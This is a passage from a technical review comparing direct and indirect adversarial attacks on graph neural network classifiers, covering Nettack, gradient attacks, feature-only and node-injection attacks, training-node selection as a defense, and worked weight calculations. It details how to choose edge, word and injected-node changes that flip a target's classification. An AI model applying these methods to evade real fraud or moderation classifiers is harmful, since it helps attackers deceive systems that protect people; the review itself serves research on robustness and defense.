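| Pubmed | 92% | 100% | 100% | 46% | 76% | 89% |

Five direct changes did about as well as 50 indirect ones on Cora and Pubmed, and better on Citeseer and PolBlogs. So at high success rates, one direct change was roughly as effective as ten indirect ones. The ratio is smaller for targets that are easy to attack. Direct attackers often needed only one or two changes, and in the 2020 results an indirect attacker could succeed against half of the papers with three to five.

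In the 2018 experiment, direct Nettack left only 6% of the blogs correctly classified. The PolBlogs row differs from that result mostly because Miller and colleagues used a smaller budget. The average blog has about 27 links, so the 2018 rule would allow about 29 changes, compared with the 20 they allowed. Papers in the citation networks average about four to six links, so a budget of 10 or 20 is generous for them.

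The same study also found a gap between direct and indirect attacks for a gradient attack, which repeatedly changes the edge with the largest gradient. With ten edges changed, it succeeded 95% of the time directly and 57% indirectly on Citeseer, 98% and 45% on Cora, and 78% and 21% on PolBlogs.

### The gap on eight victim models

The 2023 study also covered seven victim models besides the GCN. Three of them are ordinary classifiers:

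- GAT learns how much weight to give each neighbour.
- ChebNet uses a more general graph convolution, which the GCN simplifies.
- SGC is a linear model, much like Nettack's own surrogate.

The other four are attempts at a more robust model:

- Jaccard deletes edges between nodes with dissimilar features before training a GCN.
- SVD replaces the adjacency matrix with a simpler approximation that keeps only its main patterns.
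- RGCN represents nodes by probability distributions instead of fixed numbers.
- MedianGCN takes the median of the neighbours' features instead of a weighted average.

The next table compares direct and indirect attacks that each changed ten edges. The SGC results come from SGA, the faster gradient method of Li and colleagues, and the results for all the other models come from Nettack.

| Victim model | Citeseer, direct | Citeseer, indirect | Cora, direct | Cora, indirect |
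|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 99% | 68% | 99% | 57% |
| GAT | 98% | 62% | 100% | 54% |
| SGC | 94% | 62% | 100% | 57% |
| RGCN | 99% | 75% | 98% | 68% |
| MedianGCN | 96% | 58% | 99% | 54% |
| SVD | 76% | 54% | 78% | 22% |
| Jaccard | 59% | 25% | 71% | 30% |
| ChebNet | 34% | 30% | 98% | 45% |

The direct attack did better than the indirect one against every model on both networks, usually by 25 to 55 percentage points. The gap was much smaller against ChebNet. The two attacks came within four points of each other on Citeseer, and on Pubmed the direct attack reached 9% and the indirect attack 6%. The gap was small because the direct attack mostly failed, while the indirect attack did no better than usual.

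It is hard to tell why the direct attack failed against ChebNet on Pubmed. Miller and colleagues noted that ChebNet's margins on Pubmed were much higher than those of other models before any attack. Nettack also chooses its changes using an imitation of a GCN, which may be a poor guide to ChebNet. Whatever the reason, it does not apply to every dataset, since the direct attack succeeded against ChebNet 98% of the time on Cora.

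Miller and colleagues tuned each victim model partly for its margins after a direct attack with five edges, then used the same settings against indirect attacks. The models were therefore better prepared for direct attacks than for indirect ones, which probably made the direct attacks look slightly weaker than they are.

### Choosing which nodes to train on

Both studies set out to test a cheap form of protection. Miller and colleagues had noticed that a GCN was more likely to classify a node correctly when many of its neighbours were in the training set. An owner who can decide which nodes to label might therefore make the model harder to attack by choosing them well. They proposed two ways to choose:

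- StratDegree trains on the nodes with the most links in each class.
- GreedyCover adds one node at a time, each time taking the one with the most neighbours that still have few or no labelled nodes next to them.

Like the usual random choice, both methods used 10% of the nodes for training.

Selecting training nodes with GreedyCover or StratDegree often made indirect attacks much harder. In the 2020 study, the budget for 80% success on Citeseer rose from 12.5 edges with random training nodes to 27.9 with GreedyCover and 41.0 with StratDegree. On Cora it rose from 13.8 to 17.0 and 29.3, although the increase to 17.0 is within the margin of error. On PolBlogs, GreedyCover made the blogs harder to attack, but with StratDegree a single edge was enough to meet the weaker criterion for half of them, compared with about 42 edges for random training nodes.

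Labelling more nodes at random did not give the same protection. When Miller and colleagues raised the random training set on Citeseer from 10% to 30% of the nodes, the budget an attacker needed for 80% success rose only from 12.5 to 14.9 edges, after peaking at 19.8 with 15% of the nodes. The average node had fewer labelled neighbours under StratDegree or GreedyCover than with a random 25% of the nodes, so the number of labelled neighbours cannot fully explain the difference.

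The researchers also considered an attacker who knows how the owner chooses the training nodes. Nettack changes how many links nodes have, so it could alter which nodes StratDegree or GreedyCover would pick. They adapted Nettack to leave the training set unchanged, and the results stayed about the same. A more aggressive attacker might instead try to push useful nodes out of the training set.

Direct attacks were much less sensitive to the choice. The 2023 results for a GCN show the contrast:

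| Network | Training nodes | Direct, 5 edges | Indirect, 10 edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | Random | 94% | 68% |
| Citeseer | StratDegree | 98% | 47% |
| Citeseer | GreedyCover | 91% | 41% |
| Cora | Random | 93% | 57% |
| Cora | StratDegree | 93% | 46% |
| Cora | GreedyCover | 90% | 38% |
| Pubmed | Random | 92% | 46% |
| Pubmed | StratDegree | 95% | 60% |
| Pubmed | GreedyCover | 94% | 54% |

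GreedyCover cut the success rate of indirect attacks by 27 percentage points on Citeseer and 19 on Cora, but that of direct attacks by only three, which widened the gap between them. Much of the protection disappeared when the indirect attacker had a large budget. With 50 edges, the indirect attack on Cora still succeeded 90% of the time under GreedyCover, compared with 94% for random training nodes.

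On Pubmed both methods made the GCN easier to attack. Miller and colleagues suspected that this had to do with Pubmed's features, which reveal a paper's class unusually well. They tested this with indirect Nettack attacks on artificial graphs of 1,200 nodes, in which they could control the homophily and how informative the features were. The benefit of choosing the training nodes did shrink as the features became more informative, and also as homophily fell.

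The choice of training nodes sometimes affected how often direct attacks succeeded. It made a large difference on two networks when combined with Jaccard, a defense that removes suspicious edges. On Citeseer, direct attacks with ten edges succeeded against Jaccard 59% of the time with randomly selected training nodes and 26% with nodes selected by GreedyCover. On Pubmed, the success rate fell from 95% with random selection to 33% with GreedyCover and 25% with StratDegree. On Cora, however, GreedyCover raised the rate slightly, from 71% to 76%.

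### Which findings have later tests?

The studies by Miller and colleagues used random targets, fixed budgets and more victim models, and they confirm the main 2018 result that direct attacks are much stronger than indirect ones. They did not test CLN or DeepWalk, vary how much of the graph the attacker sees, or separate targets by their number of links. The evidence on those questions still comes from the original experiment, and the 75% figure for indirect attackers comes from a single network.

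Nettack is still in use, for example as one of the attacks in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026). *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani, 2026) compares Nettack's direct and indirect modes when the attacker can change only words, and finds a much smaller gap. With five changes on Cora, direct attacks succeeded 19.5% of the time and indirect attacks 16.5%. Most of the direct attack's advantage therefore seems to come from access to the target's edges.

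## Why does changing the target's own edges do more?

In Nettack's surrogate, an edge change affects the target's prediction only through the weights in the target's row of Â². Direct attacks are stronger because changing one of the target's own edges shifts these weights much more than changing an edge one step away.

### One added edge

Suppose the graph is tree-like, meaning that it has no short loops, and every node has three neighbours. Counting the self-link, d is 4 for every node, so each two-step route adds 1/4 to the sum in an entry of Â², and the square root that divides the sum is also 4. The target t therefore has these weights in its row:

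- t itself: four routes, one through each neighbour and one through its own self-link, so (4 × 1/4)/4 = 0.25;
- each neighbour: two routes, because the self-link step can come first or last, so (2 × 1/4)/4 = 0.125;
- each node two steps away: one route, so (1/4)/4 = 0.0625.

There are three neighbours and six nodes two steps away, so the whole row adds up to 1.

A direct attacker links t to a node g in a distant part of the graph, where another class is common. This raises d to 5 for both nodes. The weight of g becomes (1/5 + 1/5)/√(5 × 5) = 0.080. The three other neighbours of g are now two steps from the target, and each gets (1/5)/√(5 × 4) = 0.0447, or 0.134 together, so the new edge adds a total weight of 0.214.

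An indirect attacker has to link g to one of the target's neighbours, say p. The only route from t to g then runs through p, so g has a weight of (1/5)/√(4 × 5) = 0.045. The neighbours of g are three steps from t and have zero weight.

| Nodes | No attack | Edge t–g (direct) | Edge p–g (indirect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | 0.250 | 0.230 | 0.238 |
| its three neighbours | 0.375 | 0.302 | 0.351 |
| six nodes two steps away | 0.375 | 0.335 | 0.350 |
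| g | 0 | 0.080 | 0.045 |
| three neighbours of g | 0 | 0.134 | 0 |
| **Surrogate loss** | **−1** | **−0.653** | **−0.893** |

In the last row, every original node has a score of −1, which favours the true class, and g and its neighbours have +1. The direct edge raises the loss by 0.347 and the indirect edge by 0.107, less than a third as much.

Part of the difference comes from dilution. The target's link count appears in the denominator of every weight in its row, so adding a link to the target reduces the influence of all its old surroundings, whose combined weight falls from 1 to 0.867. The indirect edge instead raises p's link count, which weakens p and the routes through it but does not affect the other two neighbours, so the combined weight of the old surroundings falls only to 0.938.

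Deleting edges favors direct attacks even more. Cutting the link between t and p separates the target from p and the two nodes behind it, which raises the loss by 0.097. If the attacker instead cuts a link between p and one of those two nodes, the loss falls by 0.023, because p has fewer links and so p and its remaining links count for more.

### Margin and degree

The number of edges the attacker needs depends on the target's margin before the attack. In the example, the margin was 1 because all the original nodes had a score of −1 and the weights added up to 1. Changing all those scores to −0.1 would make the target easier to attack, while changing them to −2 would make it harder. The next table assumes that the attacker only adds edges, always to new nodes like g, and that the indirect attacker spreads them as evenly as possible over the three neighbours.

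| Margin before the attack | Direct edges needed | Indirect edges needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 5 | 21 |
| 2 | 10 | 50 |

The gap widens with the margin because everything an indirect attacker adds has to reach the target through the same three neighbours. Each new link to p dilutes the earlier ones, so the new nodes behind p can never have a combined weight above 0.224, however many there are. This fits the experiments of Miller and colleagues, in which indirect attackers needed only a few edges for the easier half of the papers and many more for the rest.

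The target's degree, its number of links, matters for a similar reason. If the target has 20 neighbours while every other node still has three, its row adds up to 1.98, because dividing by the square root of d only partly offsets the extra neighbours. One direct edge then adds a weight of 0.087 instead of 0.214, and closes 7% of the distance to a misclassification instead of 35%. A direct attacker who only adds edges needs 23 of them, but the 2018 rule allows 22, so the attack fails. For the target with three neighbours, the same rule allows exactly the five edges required.

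Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Gradient Attack on Network Embedding*, measured how a target's degree affects attacks on real networks. The direct version of their gradient attack, FGA, had to change an average of 3.2 edges for random Cora papers and 6.6 for the 40 papers with the most links. On PolBlogs, it had to change an average of 8.8 edges for random blogs and 15.3 for the best-connected ones. With a limit of 20 edge changes, it succeeded on 86% of the random blogs and 45% of the best-connected ones.

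The degree of the new neighbour seems to matter too. In *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2025) proved that a new neighbour with few links influences the target more than one with many. But their proof covers a GCN with one layer, where the new neighbour's weight is 1/√(d(t)·d(g)), with degrees counted after the change. With two layers, the new neighbour's own neighbours also influence the target. If g had ten neighbours instead of three, its own weight would fall from 0.080 to 0.037, but the total weight brought in would rise slightly, to 0.223. A node with few links still has an advantage in practice, because the attacker depends less on the classes of that node's neighbours.

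### Influence as a random walk

The weights in the example can also be read as probabilities. Xu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks*, defined the influence of node y on node x by how strongly x's final representation responds to small changes in y's features. They summed the absolute values of all the partial derivatives, then scaled the sums so that the influences on x add up to 1. They proved that in a GCN with k layers, the expected influence of y on x equals the probability that a random walk of k steps from x ends at y. At each step, the walker picks one of the current node's links at random, including the self-link.

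In the three-neighbour graph, a two-step walk from the target ends at t with probability 0.25, at each neighbour with 0.125 and at each node two steps away with 0.0625. These are exactly the weights in the target's row. After an attack, what matters is how often the walk ends at g or one of g's neighbours:

- Through the indirect edge, the walker must step from t to p and then from p to g. The probability is 1/4 × 1/5 = 0.05.
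- Through the direct edge, the walker can step to g straight away and then avoid returning to t, which has probability 1/5 × 4/5. Or it can stay at t first and then step to g, with probability 1/5 × 1/5. Together these make 0.20.

A direct edge requires one particular step, which the walker can take on either move, while an indirect edge requires two particular steps in the right order. The walk also explains dilution, because its probabilities add up to 1 and any probability the new nodes gain must come from the old ones. Adding a third layer narrows the gap only a little, to 0.23 against 0.0625.

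The theorem of Xu and colleagues assumes a GCN that takes a plain average over each node's links, whereas Kipf and Welling's version divides by √(d(u)·d(v)). The two give similar results when the nodes at the start and end of the walk have similar numbers of links, which is why the probabilities of 0.20 and 0.05 are close to the weights of 0.214 and 0.045.

The theorem also makes a stronger assumption, that every path through the network is active with the same probability. This is a simplification, because the ReLU can block some paths, and which ones it blocks depends on the features and the learned weights. Still, when Xu and colleagues plotted the influences in trained GCNs next to the random-walk probabilities, the two looked alike. Nettack's surrogate has no ReLU, so it doesn't need this assumption.

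Influence also measures only how much g counts in the target's prediction, not whether g's words favour the wrong class. And it describes changes to features on a fixed graph, while an edge change replaces one random walk with another, so the example has to compare the walks before and after the attack.

Ma, Ding and Mei (2020), in *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, used the theorem to plan attacks without seeing the model's weights or predictions. Their attacker adds the same small change to the features of a few chosen nodes and tries to lower accuracy across the whole graph. They showed that changing node i raises the loss, in expectation and for small changes, in proportion to

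Σ [Mᴸ](j,i),

where the sum runs over all nodes j, and [Mᴸ](j,i) is the probability that a walk of L steps from j ends at i. Besides the assumption about active paths, this requires that all nodes' labels follow the same distribution and that the model's mistakes depend only on the true class. An attacker with a single target would care about only one term of the sum, the one for walks that start at the target. In the three-neighbour graph that term is largest for the target itself.

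When Ma and colleagues attacked the nodes with the largest sums, the loss rose clearly, but stronger changes stopped producing more misclassifications. They attributed this to diminishing returns, because attacking another node often affected predictions that were already wrong. Their results are for attacks on many nodes at once, but the same point applies to a single target. A random walk can estimate how much an attacker shifts a prediction, but the class changes only if the shift exceeds the margin.

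### Why the attacker can ignore most of the graph

In a graph with N nodes, an attacker who could change any edge could choose from N(N − 1)/2 pairs of nodes, which is about 2.2 million on Citeseer and 194 million on Pubmed. A direct attacker considers only the N − 1 pairs that include the target, which is 2,109 on Citeseer and 19,716 on Pubmed.

Almost all of the discarded pairs are useless against a two-layer model with fixed weights. An edge affects the target's row only if at least one of its ends is within two steps of the target. In the three-neighbour graph, ten nodes are that close, so only about 10N of the roughly N²/2 pairs have any effect. Six of the ten nodes are two steps away. A new edge at one of these six brings no new node into the row and only lowers the weight of one existing node from 0.0625 to 0.0559, which raises the loss by 0.007. A new edge at a neighbour raises the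 loss by 0.107, and one at the target raises it by 0.347.

In the example, a greedy attacker free to add any edge in the graph would choose five direct ones. Direct edges lose some of their effect as the attacker adds more, so switching to the neighbours might eventually work better. But the fifth direct edge, which changes the prediction when the margin is 1, still raises the loss by 0.138, more than the first indirect edge would.

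This argument leaves out retraining, since an edge far from the target can still change the weights that the owner's model learns.

Chen and colleagues tested how much the restriction weakens the attack. They ran FGA on 20 random nodes from each class, allowing it to change any edge, only the target's edges, or only other edges, and then retrained the GCN. The table gives the average number of edges changed, with the success rate in brackets. Each attack could change up to 20 edges, and failed attacks counted as 20 changes in the average.

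| Network | Any edge | Only the target's edges | Only other edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2.5 (100%) | 3.2 (100%) | 6.8 (88%) |
| Citeseer | 3.5 (100%) | 3.9 (100%) | 7.7 (91%) |
| PolBlogs | 8.4 (88%) | 8.8 (86%) | 17.6 (26%) |

On each network, an attacker limited to changing the target's own edges needed less than one more edge than an unrestricted attacker, while one barred from changing those edges needed at least twice as many. The true increase on PolBlogs must be larger than the measured one, because three quarters of the indirect attacks there failed and were counted as only 20 edges each. The altered graphs had similar effects on five other methods, such as DeepWalk. Averaged over these and the GCN, attackers limited to the target's edges needed 0.5 to 0.9 more edges than unrestricted ones. *Graphfool* (2021), which introduced another attack, made the same three-way comparison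 and also found direct attacks typically more effective than indirect ones.

These averages don't show which edges the unrestricted attack chose, so they are only indirect evidence that it mostly chose edges at the target. It may sometimes have found a good edge elsewhere, which would explain its small lead. But if the best edges had often been elsewhere, its lead should have been much larger.

The weights can shorten the list of candidates even further. Fang and colleagues gave each possible new edge at the target a score, which multiplies the new neighbour's weight by how much its predicted class probabilities differ from the target's. Their simplest attack, NGA, scores the edges once on the original graph and adds the highest-scoring ones. NMA, a more careful version, keeps five candidates for each edge in the budget and then chooses among them step by step, as Nettack does. The researchers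 attacked 1,000 random test nodes per network, with a budget equal to the target's number of links and no retraining. These are the success rates against a GCN:

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGA | 75% | 62% | 91% |
| NMA | 94% | 93% | 98% |
| Nettack, edges only | 90% | 83% | 97% |

Even NGA, which never checks how an edge affects the target's prediction, succeeded against most targets. NMA has only 20 candidates when the target has four links, but it still beat Nettack, which considers every possible edge at the target. The comparison favours NMA because it chooses its changes using a GCN, while Nettack uses a linear model. When the victim model was also linear, Nettack did better than NMA on Cora and Pubmed.

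On Cora, none of the new neighbours that NMA chose belonged to the target's own class, and on Citeseer only 1% did. About 69% of those on Cora did not belong to the target's second most likely class either. An attacker who can link nodes directly to the target therefore has many harmful neighbours to choose from.

### Attacks that change only words

Mafi and colleagues found on Cora that the gap between direct and indirect attacks is much smaller when the attacker can change only words. In the three-neighbour graph, each neighbour has half the target's weight, so adding a word to a neighbour should have half the effect of adding it to the target. For edges, the ratio of direct to indirect effect was more than three to one for the first change and grew with further changes.

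Besides Nettack, Mafi and colleagues tested their own attack, SepAttack, which calculates the best changes with a formula instead of searching for them. The formula is based on what they call the separation principle. For an attack on the whole graph, they proved that the most damaging change to the features of a linear GCN, for a given total size, is the product of two independent parts:

- how much to change each node, which is proportional to √d and depends only on the graph;
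- how much to change each feature, which depends only on the model's weights.

For a single target, the two parts become the two factors of Nettack's feature score Υ. SepAttack multiplies them and makes the allowed word changes with the largest products, so the two attacks would rank the words identically if they used the same linear model and the same wrong class.

SepAttack took about 5 milliseconds per target on Cora, compared with about 350 for Nettack. It also succeeded more often, perhaps because it uses the victim model's own weights and is not restricted by Nettack's rules about which words are unnoticeable.

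The next table shows how often each attack changed the prediction of a two-layer GCN.

| Network | Attack | 1 word | 2 words | 3 words | 4 words | 5 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Nettack, direct | 8.0% | 15.0% | 17.5% | 18.5% | 19.5% |
| Cora | Nettack, indirect | 6.0% | 10.0% | 12.0% | 16.0% | 16.5% |
| Cora | SepAttack, direct | 13.0% | 17.5% | 20.0% | 22.0% | 23.0% |
| Cora | SepAttack, indirect | 9.5% | 13.0% | 16.0% | 18.5% | 19.0% |
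| Citeseer | Nettack, direct | 5.5% | 8.0% | 8.5% | 9.5% | 10.5% |
| Citeseer | Nettack, indirect | 5.0% | 7.5% | 8.5% | 9.5% | 10.0% |
| Citeseer | SepAttack, direct | 8.5% | 11.0% | 14.0% | 17.5% | 19.5% |
| Citeseer | SepAttack, indirect | 7.5% | 9.0% | 11.5% | 13.0% | 15.5% |

The direct attacks were usually ahead, but never by more than 5.5 percentage points. The results also fit the predicted two-to-one ratio. For both attacks on both networks, two indirect word changes did at least as well as one direct change, and four did at least as well as two. Indirect attackers often did slightly better than predicted, possibly because they can add the most harmful word to several neighbours, while a direct attacker can add it to the target only once and then has to use weaker words.

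A direct word change thus has about twice the effect of an indirect one, but this hardly affects the success rate because word changes are weak. Doubling direct Nettack's budget on Cora from two words to four raised its success rate by only 3.5 points. The attacks mostly worked on targets already close to being misclassified, for which half the effect is often enough. In experiments by Miller and colleagues, direct Nettack succeeded 93% of the time on Cora when it changed five edges instead of five words.

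The evidence is limited, however. Mafi and colleagues used 40 targets per network and repeated the experiment five times, so each percentage is based on 200 attacks. Nettack's lead of 3 points on Cora with five words corresponds to six attacks, and its lead of half a point on Citeseer to one. They tested one victim model on two citation networks whose features record only whether each word is present. They did not run edge attacks on the same targets, so comparing edges with words means comparing different studies.

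In *Scalable Attack on Graph Data by Injecting Vicious Nodes* (2020), the attacker adds new nodes to the graph and has much more freedom over their features than Nettack has over those of existing nodes. The attack was still far less successful when the new nodes could not link directly to the target, so control over features did not make up for losing access to the target's edges.

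## When does an indirect attack come close?

A direct attacker needs access to the target, which many real attackers lack. Zügner and colleagues thought an attacker, such as a fraudster with hijacked accounts, probably controls a few nodes but not the target. Direct attacks suit an attacker who owns the target. Chen and colleagues pointed out that people can easily manage their own links but know little about links beyond their friends, so a user who wants to hide from a classifier would attack directly. They also thought some attackers would prefer indirect changes because these are harder to notice.

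Sometimes the attacker cannot change any edges and can only alter the features of other nodes. In a network of sensors, for example, the connections may be fixed, and the attacker can only falsify sensor readings. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem* (2021) describes an attacker who hacks a handful of social media users and changes their demographic details, so that a recommender system shows certain political content to other users. Mafi and colleagues found these feature-only attacks weak, but they let the attacker change at most five words.

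### Changing the words of one other node

Takahashi (2020), in *Indirect Adversarial Attacks via Poisoning Neighbors for Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced POISONPROBE, which changes the features of a single attacker node and leaves all edges alone. Despite the word "poisoning" in the title, it is an evasion attack, because the victim model stays fixed. The attacker picks a wrong class t in advance and looks for new features x′ for the attacker node, in place of the old ones x, that minimise

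‖x′ − x‖ + λ · max(0, S − Sₜ),

where Sₜ is the target's score for class t and S is its highest score for any other class. The first term measures the size of the change. The second is zero once the model assigns the target to class t. The number λ sets how much the second term counts. For each value of λ, the program takes 1,000 gradient steps. It then lowers λ if it found a successful change and raises it if not, and after nine rounds it returns the smallest successful change. Each feature may take any value between 0 and 1.

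Takahashi tested each distance on 200 random combinations of target, wrong class and attacker node. These are the success rates against a two-layer GCN:

| Attack | Steps from the target | Cora-ML | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| POISONPROBE | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| POISONPROBE | 2 | 92% | 100% |
| POISONPROBE | 3 | 0% | 8% |
| Nettack, one attacker node | 1 | 68% | 55% |

The 8% should be impossible, because in a two-layer GCN with fixed weights, the features of a node three steps away do not affect the target's prediction. The same problem occurs with a three-layer GCN on Citeseer, where 6% of the attacks from four steps away succeeded. Takahashi concluded that an m-layer GCN is vulnerable within m steps, and did not explain these exceptions. A mistake in measuring distances could have caused them. If so, some of the "two-step" attacks on Citeseer may have come from neighbours. The Cora-ML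 results are zero where they should be, so they are safer to rely on.

The comparison with Nettack is uneven. POISONPROBE had no limit on the size of its changes. Takahashi did not fix a budget for Nettack either, but added one change at a time until another no longer helped. The bigger difference is that Nettack has to switch whole words or edges, while POISONPROBE can change every word a little. Suppose that 716 of Cora-ML's 1,433 words are missing from the attacker's paper, and that adding any of them would push the prediction equally towards the wrong class. Adding one word is a change of size 1. Raising all 716 from 0 to 0.037 is also a change of size 1, but has about 27 times the effect. Nobody could make that change to a real paper, since a word is either in it or not. Nettack had an easier goal, since it apparently only had to produce some wrong class, while POISONPROBE had to produce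 a particular one.

Distance matters much less when there is no limit on the size of the change. In the three-neighbour graph from the last section, every node has a score of −1, and the weights are 0.25 for the target, 0.125 for a neighbour and 0.0625 for a node two steps away. An attacker who can change the words of only one node has to raise its score to 3 if that node is the target, to 7 if it is a neighbour, and to 15 if it is two steps away. If the features can be changed enough, all three attacks succeed. The experiments on Cora-ML are consistent with this, since changes smaller than 1 were enough for over 90% of the attacks from one step away but only about 40% of those from two steps away.

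Large changes also have side effects, because the attacker node influences other nodes besides the target. On Cora-ML, attacks from one step away changed the predictions for a median of 4 other nodes, and attacks from two steps away changed a median of 13.5. Takahashi added a penalty for these side effects, but it reduced them only slightly. The side effects weaken the argument that indirect attacks are harder to notice.

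### The same limit for every position

Finkelshtein, Baskin and colleagues made a fairer comparison in *Single-Node Attack for Fooling Graph Neural Networks* (2020, revised 2022). They also changed the features of one node and kept the model fixed, but they applied the same limit wherever the attacker node was. On Cora, the attacker could switch 1% of the features, or about 14 words, which is a lot because the average Cora paper contains only about 19 of the vocabulary's words. On Pubmed, whose features are word frequencies, the attacker could change 25 of the 500 features, each by at most 0.04, the average size of a non-zero feature.

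The table gives the accuracy on test nodes after each attack, for a GCN and for GAT, the model that learns how much weight to give each neighbour:

| Attacker node | GCN, Cora | GCN, Pubmed | GAT, Cora | GAT, Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 80.5% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 75.0% |
| Random, at least two steps away | 76.5% | 75.5% | 72.4% | 70.5% |
| Random, within reach | 71.5% | 74.3% | 67.9% | 68.9% |
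| Well-chosen neighbour | 61.2% | 66.0% | 59.4% | 51.5% |
| The target itself | 53.4% | 46.3% | 55.4% | 47.7% |

The attack on the GCN from two steps away lowered accuracy on Cora by only 4 percentage points, but POISONPROBE almost always succeeded from that distance on Cora-ML. The limit on the changes probably explains most of the difference.

Attacking through a well-chosen neighbour was much more effective. Against the GCN, it lowered accuracy on Cora by 19 points, compared with 27 for the direct attack. The gap was wider on Pubmed, where the indirect attack lowered accuracy by 12.5 points and the direct attack by 32. Against GAT, the indirect attack came within about four points of the direct one on both networks, roughly the variation between runs. GAT calculates each neighbour's weight from the features, so an attacker who changes a neighbour's words may also be able to increase its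 weight.

Using more attacker nodes also makes an indirect attack stronger. With five random attacker nodes instead of one, the GCN's accuracy on Pubmed fell to 59.7%. Each node had its own full allowance of changes, so the attacker could make five times as many changes as in a direct attack, but still did less damage than a direct attack did.

### One edge from anywhere in the graph

Finkelshtein and colleagues also tested attacks that change a single edge. In the strongest one, the attacker uses the gradient to choose an edge from anywhere in the graph. It cut the GCN's accuracy to 29.7% on Cora and 15.3% on Pubmed. The attacker can choose an edge at the target, however, so these results don't measure indirect attacks alone.

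The paper does not report how many of the chosen edges were connected to the target, but most of them probably were, because a single edge overturned at least 63% of the correct predictions on Cora and 81% on Pubmed. Miller and colleagues' indirect attacks needed many more edges to succeed that often, and Chen and colleagues' gradient attack gained little from also being able to choose edges elsewhere.

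The comparison with Miller and colleagues is not exact. Finkelshtein and colleagues' models were probably easier to attack because they were trained on 60 labelled Pubmed papers, while Miller and colleagues' were trained on about 2,000. Still, this is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The result is therefore better evidence for the strength of direct edge changes than of indirect ones.

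Against GAT, however, free choice of the attacker node helped little. It lowered accuracy on Cora to 67.8%, compared with 70.5% for a random attacker node. Either the gradient poorly predicted which edges would affect GAT, or GAT gave the new neighbours little weight.

Finkelshtein and colleagues also reported that their single-edge attacks beat Nettack-In on some networks. However, the two sets of figures are not comparable, because the researchers copied the Nettack-In figures from the 2018 paper, whose experiments selected targets differently and retrained the victim model after each attack.

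### Adding a new node

In a node injection attack, the attacker creates a new node, chooses its features and links it to existing nodes. Lan and Yuan (2026) argue in *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* that this is practical because an attacker can often open new accounts but cannot edit existing records. How practical it is also depends on who can create links. A new paper can cite any older paper, and a new account can often follow a public one, but a friendship usually needs the other person's consent.

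If the new node links to the target, the attack is neither clearly direct nor clearly indirect. It would count as indirect under Zügner and colleagues' formula, because the attacker controls the new node and not the target. But the target gains an edge, and an indirect attack must not change the target's edges. The attack is not direct either, because the attacker cannot change the target's words, delete its links or connect it to existing nodes.

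Injection makes more sense as a separate category, and *JANUS* (2025) treats it as one by distinguishing attacks that add nodes from attacks that keep the same set of nodes. The budgets also differ. *Navigating the Black Box* (2025), for instance, limits the number of new nodes and the links each can have, so a budget of one new node is hard to compare with a budget of one changed edge or word.

In its effect on the prediction, an injected node linked to the target is close to a direct attack. Suppose the attacker adds a node s to the three-neighbour graph and links it only to the target. Counting self-links, d is now 5 for the target and 2 for s, so the weight of s in the target's row is

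(1/5 + 1/2)/√(5 × 2) = 0.221.

An existing node g, linked to the target in the same way, had a weight of only 0.080 because it had three other links. The combined weight of the original nodes falls from 1 to 0.927. The attack succeeds if s has a score above 0.927/0.221, or about 4.2. That is much less than the 7 an existing neighbour would need, and not far above the 3 the target itself would need. The attacker also chooses all of the new node's words, so there are no old words to outweigh.

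Finkelshtein and colleagues attacked a GCN on Pubmed using one new node and one edge to the target. The GCN's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 10.1%, far below the 46.3% when they changed the target's own features.

Lan and Yuan's attack, TIRBA, works without access to the model's weights. It sends altered graphs to the victim model and uses reinforcement learning to find features that increase the model's error on the target. To speed up the search, it steers the new node's features towards the average features of the target's second most likely class. The experiments allowed one new node with one edge, and TIRBA always uses the first edge to link the new node to the target. All the learning therefore went into the features. These are the shares of targets that the GCN misclassified:

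| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Cora-ML | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 31.6% | 21.5% | 23.7% |
| Random injection | 23.7% | 37.0% | 22.8% | 62.8% |
| TIRBA | 63.8% | 74.0% | 58.9% | 88.8% |

Random injection did more than half of the damage on Pubmed but little on the other three networks, where the attack worked because of TIRBA's choice of features. Pubmed may differ because its features are usually small numbers, while TIRBA can produce values of up to 1. If the random nodes also had unusually large values and nothing scaled them down, they could have outweighed the target's real neighbours whatever words they contained.

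### Conditions that narrow the gap

Large feature changes help an indirect attacker most, but the choice of attacker node also matters. Finkelshtein and colleagues' simple rule is to use the target's neighbour with the fewest links. This requires no access to the model, yet on most of their networks it worked better than choosing the node by its gradient.

The weights in the surrogate show why. In the three-neighbour graph, suppose one neighbour of the target, p, has a different number of links from the other nodes. The table compares the effect of adding a word to p with that of adding it to the target:

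| Links of p | Weight of p | Weight of the target | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.265 | 0.313 | 85% |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.250 | 50% |
| 20 | 0.032 | 0.199 | 16% |

If p has no links except the one to the target, changing its words is almost as effective as changing the target's. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem* excludes nodes with many links from the attacker's control, because controlling such important nodes would be unrealistic. That restriction makes sense for an attack on the whole graph, but it would hardly hinder an attack on a single target, because the neighbours with few links are often the best ones to control.

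Takahashi used a similar rule for attacker nodes two steps from the target. Each candidate's score is the sum of 1/(number of links) over the neighbours it shares with the target. Apart from self-links, this is the sum in the formula for Â², so a candidate scores highly if it has many routes to the target through nodes with few links. On Cora-ML, POISONPROBE succeeded 99% of the time from the highest-scoring candidate and 89.5% from the lowest-scoring one. The average size of the change was 4.8 for the highest-scoring candidate and 44.7 for the lowest-scoring one.

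The second number cannot be an ordinary distance, because two lists of 1,433 values between 0 and 1 are at most √1433, or about 37.9, apart. If the numbers are squared distances, the changes were equivalent to switching about 5 and 45 whole words. Either way, a much smaller change was enough when the attacker node was well chosen.

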